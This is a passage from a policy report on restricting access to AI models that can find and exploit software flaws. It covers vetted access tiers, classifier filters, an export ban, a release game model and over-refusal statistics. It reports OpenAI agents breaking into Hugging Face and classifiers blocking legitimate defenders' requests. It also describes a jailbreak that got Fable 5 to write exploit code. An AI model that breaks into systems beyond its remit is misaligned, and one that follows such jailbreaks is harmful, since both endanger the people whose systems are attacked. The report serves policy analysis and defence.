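Some critics accept all this but see no need for a new body. Alex Stamos, now at the security firm Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that the private sector was doing a great job and that the government should rebuild CISA instead. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation, and Chainguard have also started coordination projects, bringing the total to at least four with Gold Eagle. If these projects don't share reports, they will duplicate each other's work, which is the problem a clearinghouse is supposed to solve. Gold Eagle may therefore be most useful if it connects the others.

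### A store of unpatched flaws

A central list of flaws attracts thieves. Moussouris asked why anyone would hack more than a thousand open-source projects when a single database holds all their secrets. A similar theft has happened on a smaller scale. In 2015 Mozilla disclosed that an intruder had read private entries in its bug tracker, including 53 severe vulnerabilities. Ten of those had no patch when the intruder read them, and Mozilla believed that attackers had used information from the tracker against Firefox users.

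Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how much faster the clearinghouse gets flaws repaired. If it doesn't speed up repair, it only gives thieves a second place to steal from. For example, suppose it handled 5,000 flaws and cut the average wait for a patch from 200 days to 100. If attackers had a 0.1% chance per day of rediscovering each flaw, the shorter wait would prevent about 430 rediscoveries. A 1% chance that thieves copied the whole list before the patches were ready would expose 50 flaws on average. The clearinghouse would therefore reduce the number of flaws attackers obtain unless the chance of theft exceeded about 9%.

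This calculation somewhat understates the clearinghouse's risk, because losing 5,000 flaws in one night would be worse than losing the same number over several years. Gold Eagle could reduce the danger by deleting a flaw's technical details once the product's maker confirms that it has them, and keeping only the product's name and the date. In July officials were still building a way to distribute flaws without leaks, according to The Record.

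### Leaving a voluntary scheme

A developer can stop cooperating whenever notifying the government does it more harm than good. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models narrowly or if reviews are too short. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden write in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or being chosen as trusted partners.

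Developers also have a reason to keep quiet. In June the administration made Anthropic take its newest models offline over security worries, then relented weeks later. Companies may now fear that a frank warning will lead to an order to withdraw their product. Having the same office promise developers a friendly review and threaten them with a shutdown is likely to make some of them less candid.

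Congress could require testing, but the proposals that the Congressional Research Service listed in July fit the problem poorly. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluation of certain systems before use, but it mainly addresses discrimination, for example in hiring or lending, rather than hacking. A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 comes closer because it includes security testing of frontier models. Some lawmakers have drafted bills to give CAISI a permanent legal basis. None of these had passed when the two sources described them.

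A compulsory scheme would need a threshold that developers can read, because it would be unfair to punish a company for breaking a secret rule. Such a scheme would also not cover developers abroad, including the maker of the open-weight model that came closest to Mythos Preview at writing exploits.

### CISA's missing staff

Reports are useful only if someone can act on them, and the US agency with the most experience of doing so, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), has shrunk. The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, says the Trump administration has cut CISA's staff by a third, forced out nearly all its senior career officials and proposed cutting another $700 million from its budget. Michael Daniel, a White House cyber coordinator under President Obama, said the agency lacked "the bench strength" to help shape AI policy, according to Axios'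 *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026).

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's work with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA had no visible part in it. Four weeks later CISA was still missing from public discussion of the task force, and experts thought this could hamper work with infrastructure operators (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*).

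CISA still helps run Gold Eagle, sets repair deadlines for federal agencies and joined the FBI and the NSA in October's warning about PHP. Its absence from a task force probably matters less than its loss of staff. Helping a thousand small water companies act on a national warning takes many more people than writing one. The Treasury has neither the people for that work nor the long relationships with researchers and software makers that Moussouris considers essential.

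### The cryptography notice of December 2026

On 2 December the NSA announced that leading AI companies had privately told the government about previously unknown weaknesses in current encryption. The agency did not name the companies or the encryption methods. It called the threat "significant" and told operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to immediately speed up their move to stronger encryption, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

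The weaknesses don't fully fit any of the existing schemes. They are flaws, but they seem to lie in mathematical methods that many programs share, so there may be no single maker to notify or patch to install. They are also evidence of what the models can do. No public information shows whether the developers reported them through the framework under Executive Order 14409, through Gold Eagle or informally, such as by telephone.

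The notice recommends post-quantum cryptography, methods designed to withstand quantum computers, which could one day break much of today's encryption. The White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) had already ordered agencies to remove as much of that risk as feasible by the end of 2030.

Later the same day the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director issued a joint statement that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Many readers took this as a contradiction of the NSA's first announcement, but both can be true. A spy can record encrypted messages now and read them once he can break the method. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expresses the danger as an inequality:

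x + y > z

- x is how long the data must stay secret.
- y is how long the move to new encryption will take.
- z is how long it will be before someone can break the old encryption.

If a ministry's files must stay secret for 10 years and the move takes four, the ministry has a problem if anyone can break the old method within 14 years. An AI discovery that cut z from 15 years to eight would create such a problem without letting anyone read a single message today. Files sent this week would become readable two years too soon. (The figures are invented, since nobody has published an estimate of z that takes the new findings into account.)

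In its favour, the notice reached the public quickly and gave attackers few clues. The government assessed the findings with the companies, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, and the same night OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Cloudflare and other large companies urged everyone to switch. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it could have gained from keeping the weaknesses secret. It warned people instead, although it may have had little choice, because several companies already knew about them and could have published.

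The secrecy also made the advice hard to judge. On 30 November Anthropic had published a finding about structured lattices, the mathematics behind some of the main post-quantum methods. Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat* reports that Anthropic saw no practical consequences for current systems, and a US official said the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery. Readers still had to accept, without seeing the evidence, that the old methods were worse and that they should move quickly to new methods related to those AI had just been used to study.

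Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said his company had been briefed and called the matter "a big deal", but could not give details, according to The Straits Times' *‘Do not ignore this’: Tech giants urge encryption overhaul after AI warning*. Briefed companies may know which of their systems to change first. A hospital with three technicians has only the general advice, and the joint statement gave no timetable or technical requirements.

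## Restricting who may use the models

A developer whose model can write exploits may decide to limit who gets it, or a government may order it to. Since April 2026 developers and the US government have restricted models in five ways, often combining several of them:

- **Delay:** nobody outside the company gets the model until later.
- **Chosen defenders:** the developer gives the model only to organisations it has picked, usually because they look after important software.
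- **Vetted users:** anyone may apply, and the developer checks who they are and what they do.
- **Refusals:** everyone can use the model, but it turns down risky requests.
- **State ban:** a government forbids the developer to serve certain people.

Delaying a model's release keeps it from defenders as well as attackers, so a delay helps only if somebody uses the time. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra some weeks late because it had paused work after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and because it then spent longer on safety. OpenAI had learnt of the break-in only a week after it happened, and it used the pause partly to improve its monitoring of agents.

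### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing started on 7 April with twelve named organisations: Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

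In June Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access, each of which first had to meet its security requirements. It mostly chose organisations whose software or services many others depend on. A patch from Microsoft protects every customer who installs it, so giving one company the model can protect millions of people who never use the model themselves. The launch partners later published far more flaws in their own products than before.

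A list of chosen partners can't cover everyone who needs the model. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

### Vetting the users

OpenAI relied on identity checks from the start. In April it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, while only about 40 organisations were getting Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI now offers vetted access under the name Daybreak. Anthropic expanded a similar scheme in October, described in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

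| Company and tier | Who can apply | Main uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Triage, malware analysis, checking patches |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised attack tests and controlled research on flaws |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Triage, malware analysis, responding to break-ins |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Authorised attack tests and writing exploits |
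| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Attack tests on systems such as power grids and interbank payments |

An individual applying for Defense Access must show Anthropic a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm applying for Red Team Access needs evidence of its work, such as a recent credit for finding a CVE. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

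Users need further approval to get fewer refusals from OpenAI's stronger models. By the end of November, users with Daybreak Blue approval got fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but on GPT-6 Astra they also needed their organisation to have Red approval. Individuals can't apply for Red, so an independent researcher normally gets the same refusals from Astra as any other customer. OpenAI requires Red approval from everyone who wants fewer refusals on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, and a further, separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

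Companies can also give customers a model's results without giving them access to the model. Since August, business customers have been able to have Mythos 5 scan their code through a product called Claude Security, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). The customer receives a list of flaws with suggested patches, but can't ask Mythos 5 for an exploit. Some risk remains because a dishonest customer could submit a popular open-source library as their own and learn where its flaws are.

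### A public model that refuses

On 9 June, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of Glasswing partners, while Fable 5 went to the public with filters against hacking.

The filters are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check what the user asks and what the model writes. If a classifier detects a risky cyber task, it stops Fable 5 from answering and passes the request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic made the classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a user who gets slightly past them still can't do much damage.

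A jailbreak is a method of getting past such safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which unlock only tasks that were probably harmless, from narrow ones, which unlock a particular harmful task, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of harmful tasks. At the end of June, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but it doubted that anyone could make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

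### The ban on foreign users

The US government acted on a reported jailbreak three days after the release. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

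The order was an export control, a tool the government had mostly used for chips and other hardware. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known use of such powers against a particular frontier model. Under these rules, giving a foreigner access to the model can count as an export, even inside the United States. A New York bank could therefore break the rules if its own software passed questions from one of its French engineers to Fable 5.

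Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, including Americans. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers (Fortune, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the export controls on 30 June in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

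Anthropic says the letter containing the order gave no details of the government's security concern. According to the company's own tests, less capable models could find the same flaws, and all eight models it tried could write the same demonstration exploit. If so, the ban removed only capabilities that attackers could get elsewhere. Officials may have had other evidence, but they have not published any.

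The shutdown led Anthropic to train a new classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' jailbreak more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic reports that government testers at CAISI considered its safeguards extraordinarily strong. The company could probably have made this change without a worldwide shutdown, since the ban itself did not fix the jailbreak.

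In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but objected that the directive did not follow a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

### A game of release

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, use game theory to ask when a developer should release such a model. Their game has three players: an AI developer, a defender and an attacker. The developer moves first and has three options:

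- **Open release:** both sides get the new model at once.
- **Temporary lead:** the defender gets it now, and the attacker gets it after a number of weeks that the developer chooses.
- **Secrecy:** neither side gets it, and both keep using the previous model.

The defender and attacker then race over the same flaws. The attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit. The defender has to find the flaw, write, test and release a patch, and then wait about nine weeks for users to install it. Each side attempts one step a week, and a better model makes each attempt more likely to succeed. Once the patch is out, the attacker can also study it to build an exploit.

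A step with a 25% chance of success each week takes four weeks on average. Adding up the steps for a single flaw, using the chances that Landolt and colleagues give for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, shows why a lead helps:

| Developer's choice | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender releases a patch after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secrecy (both have Opus 4.6) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Open release (both have Mythos Preview) | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
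| Temporary lead (only the defender has Mythos Preview) | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

On average, the defender finishes first only if it gets the stronger model before the attacker does. Releasing the model openly speeds up both sides, but the attacker more. If the model is kept secret, the attacker is slower, but the defender also has to use the weaker model. These averages assume that the defender's lead lasts long enough, and they leave out the attacker's option of studying the patch.

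Whatever the attacker gains, the defender loses. One unit of damage is what an attacker does in a week with one exploit before anyone has installed the patch. The developer's payoff is the defender's result minus a cost for each week it keeps the model from the public:

payoff = defender's result − (cost per week × weeks of delay)

The defender's result is negative because it counts damage and the defender's own costs. With two flaws and a delay cost of 0.05 units a week, the developer does best with a lead of 24 weeks. Compared with open release, this lead improves the defender's result by 3.48 units, costs the developer 1.2 units in delay, and makes attacks about a fifth less frequent.

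### What the result depends on

The most important assumption behind restricting access is that attackers can't get an equally good model while defenders have a head start. If an attacker steals access or downloads a rival developer's model, delaying open release gives defenders no advantage.

The game also has only one defender, who gets the model immediately and can repair every flaw. In reality, a volunteer maintainer may have no access to the model or no time to write patches.

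Nobody has measured the weekly chances of success, so Landolt and colleagues had another AI model, GPT-5.1, play five security experts and estimate them from test results. The outcome depends heavily on these estimates. With the estimates for the much older GPT-4o, the defender would release a patch after about 35 weeks and the attacker would need about 39, so the defender would win on average even without a lead. The attacker therefore has the advantage partly because models have improved faster at writing exploits than at repairing flaws, and partly because the defender has more steps to complete.

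When the researchers varied their estimates at random, a temporary lead of some length remained the best choice in 80% to 95% of cases, depending on which models they compared. The best length is much less certain. It was 12 weeks with one flaw and 24 with two, and the game never has more than three flaws. The cost of delay is also a guess. For Mythos Preview, some lead remained best at every cost the researchers tried, but higher costs shortened it.

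Keeping the model secret is never better than giving defenders a lead that lasts for the whole game. Both keep the model from the public for the same time, but only the lead gives defenders a better tool. This finding does not depend on these exact numbers.

### Comparing the lead with the time repair takes

In the game, repairing a single flaw takes about 19 weeks, with ten to release the patch and nine for users to install it. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, or roughly 17 to 30 weeks, which would usually be enough time for the repair.

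Restricting access to the models leaves far too little time to clear the backlog of flaws in open-source software. Maintainers were patching about 23 of the flaws Anthropic reported each week, a rate of about 400 in four months or 700 in seven. In November, 4,458 had no known patch, and fixing them all at that rate would take nearly four years. Even if only a third are serious, fixing those first would take more than a year.

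The actual lead was short. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and in June it expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months. Two or three months later, in August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview on a test of exploit writing. If maintainers worked at a steady pace, they had patched only about 330 to 430 of the reported flaws by then.

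Large software makers can get more from a short head start than volunteers can, because they have staff to write patches and often update their customers' machines automatically. A head start helps volunteer maintainers mainly if they know which flaws to fix first. They would need only two weeks to patch the 45 or so flaws that attackers might quickly exploit, but nobody can yet identify those flaws reliably.

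### Small projects, outside researchers and other countries

When a developer helps the makers of widely used software first, it leaves others exposed. A volunteer project may be too small to be invited, an independent researcher may not qualify for the higher tiers of access, and a foreign hospital may use local software that no partner examines.

The companies have responded with money and wider access. Anthropic offered $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure open-source software, partly to patch flaws already found. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical support for people who protect essential services in the United States and abroad. Model credits don't pay volunteers to review patches, so training and support may help small projects more.

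OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists organizations outside the United States with access to its models, including NATO, the EU's ENISA, Ukraine's digital ministry and the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland. Poland's response team used the models to help find six flaws in MikroTik router software. MikroTik released fixes, and the team confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had already observed. Anyone with a MikroTik router can install them, including people in countries with no access to the models.

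Giving one national agency access does less to protect software that only local organisations use, because someone at the agency still has to examine it. The governments on OpenAI's list are all in Europe. A country outside these alliances may have to rely on open-weight models, as attackers do.

### Rival models and stolen accounts

If attackers can download a comparable model, a restriction mostly affects people who obey it. Aspen Digital, a technology policy programme at the Aspen Institute in the United States, adds that attackers may not need one. It cites the security engineer Niels Provos, who built better software around two models already on sale, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and used them to reproduce some of Mythos Preview's findings.

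Supporters can reply that a restriction only has to gain time, and that the best closed models keep moving ahead. No open-weight model is known to match GPT-6 Cyber at writing exploits. The objection is stronger when it comes to finding flaws, because older models already do that well.

Attackers could also steal access to a restricted model. As with an embargo, the risk grows with the number of organisations involved. If each has a 0.1% chance per month of losing control of an account, the chance of at least one theft in six months is about 26% with 50 organisations and about 70% with 200.

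A stolen account does less damage than a stolen copy of the model, because the developer can switch the account off. Anthropic requires its vetted users to replace their access keys at least every seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working. It also keeps most users' data so that it can check for misuse. These measures may not stop an approved tester who decides to break the law, since the illegal requests could look much like the tester's normal work.

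### When refusals hinder defenders

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's investigators asked leading commercial models to help analyse the attack. The models' safeguards blocked the requests, Aspen Digital reports, so the investigators ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have faced high refusal rates.

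Filters that block attackers also block many legitimate users, partly because most requests are legitimate. Suppose a model receives 100,000 security questions a day, 100 of them from attackers, and its filter blocks 99% of the attackers' questions and 5% of the rest. It would block 99 questions from attackers and 4,995 from legitimate users, so about 98% of the blocked questions would be legitimate. A stricter filter would catch at most one more attacker's question a day and could block thousands more from legitimate users.

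Vetting helps because approved users face fewer refusals. But Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications in two days, and an intruder can do a lot of damage in that time. A hospital therefore needs approval before an attack, or an open-weight model that its staff already know how to run. Some researchers say that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse equipped than attackers who use altered open-weight models, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

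### Companies as regulators

Anthropic and OpenAI now largely decide who may use the best tools for finding flaws. Before the June executive order, Elly Rostoum of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) wrote that Anthropic was in practice "behaving like a regulator". Organisations had spent two months lobbying the company for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). A public regulator would normally have to publish its rules, give reasons for its decisions and face appeals in court. Applicants Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic decides again.

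Axios also points out that selective access lets the companies make money from models they call dangerous. They may be able to charge more for a model that few people can have, and the warning they use to justify the restriction also advertises the model. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security software, were among the launch partners and so had a tool that some of their competitors lacked.

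A developer also loses sales by restricting a model. Landolt and colleagues warn that a developer may therefore choose a shorter lead than would be best for society. OpenAI says that a purchase or contract can't guarantee approval for Daybreak, and much of Glasswing's early use was free. The profit motive could lead a company to restrict too much or too little, which is a reason to let someone else decide.

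Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body with public and private members might eventually run projects like Glasswing. A government could run them instead, but officials can act without publishing their reasons, as they did with the June ban. An independent body would need published criteria, a way to appeal its decisions and enough technical staff to test a developer's claims.

### Aspen Digital's case for helping operators

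Aspen Digital argues that US policy has put restrictions on models ahead of help for those who run power, water and other critical infrastructure. It cites the review of models before release, the June ban, two bills introduced on 23 July, and reports that the government was considering a ban on Chinese open models. One of the bills, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a model that could cause catastrophic harm.

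None of these measures fixes a water company's software. Aspen Digital wants CISA to publish a catalogue of useful models and the software needed to run them, with worked examples and training for operators. It warns that providing models without people to check the findings would produce "noise without signal".

The argument is persuasive about repair, where the shortage is most severe. But it overstates how one-sided the policy has been, as Aspen Digital's own account partly shows. The same executive order directs CISA to help infrastructure operators get cybersecurity tools, and the government has set up Gold Eagle and given federal agencies rules for ranking flaws. CISA may also lack the staff to run a large training programme after losing a third of its workforce.

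A government can restrict who uses the models and also help operators. A ban costs it little, while helping thousands of water companies takes money and people, so cancelling the ban would not pay for the help. The two policies conflict when a restriction takes away a tool that operators already use, as happened in June.

### When a restriction is worth its cost

Restricting a model is worthwhile as long as it prevents more damage by attackers than the excluded defenders could have prevented with the model. Suppose open release would let attackers do an extra $10 million of damage a week and let the excluded defenders prevent $4 million. Restricting the model then saves a net $6 million a week. If an equally good open-weight model appears, attackers can do most of that damage anyway, so the restriction may prevent only $1 million of it. If the excluded defenders can't easily run the open-weight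 model, they still can't prevent their $4 million of damage, and the restriction costs a net $3 million a week.

Restricting a model does more good than harm only if the model gives attackers something they can't get elsewhere. Comparing it with public models on the same task would show whether it does. According to Anthropic's figures, the technique that led to the June ban gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from public models. GPT-6 Cyber does seem to be better than public models at writing exploits, although the evidence comes from OpenAI.

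The people who get early access must be able to fix the flaws they find and get the patches to users. This requirement favours software makers over companies that only want to test their own networks. Excluded defenders need a quick way to apply for access, or at least a way to get patches and warnings without using the model.

The restriction should also end when a set condition is met, such as an open-weight model reaching the same score on an independent test. The condition can differ by task. For example, a developer could let everyone use a model to find and patch flaws once rival models can do the same, while still limiting who may ask it for a working exploit.
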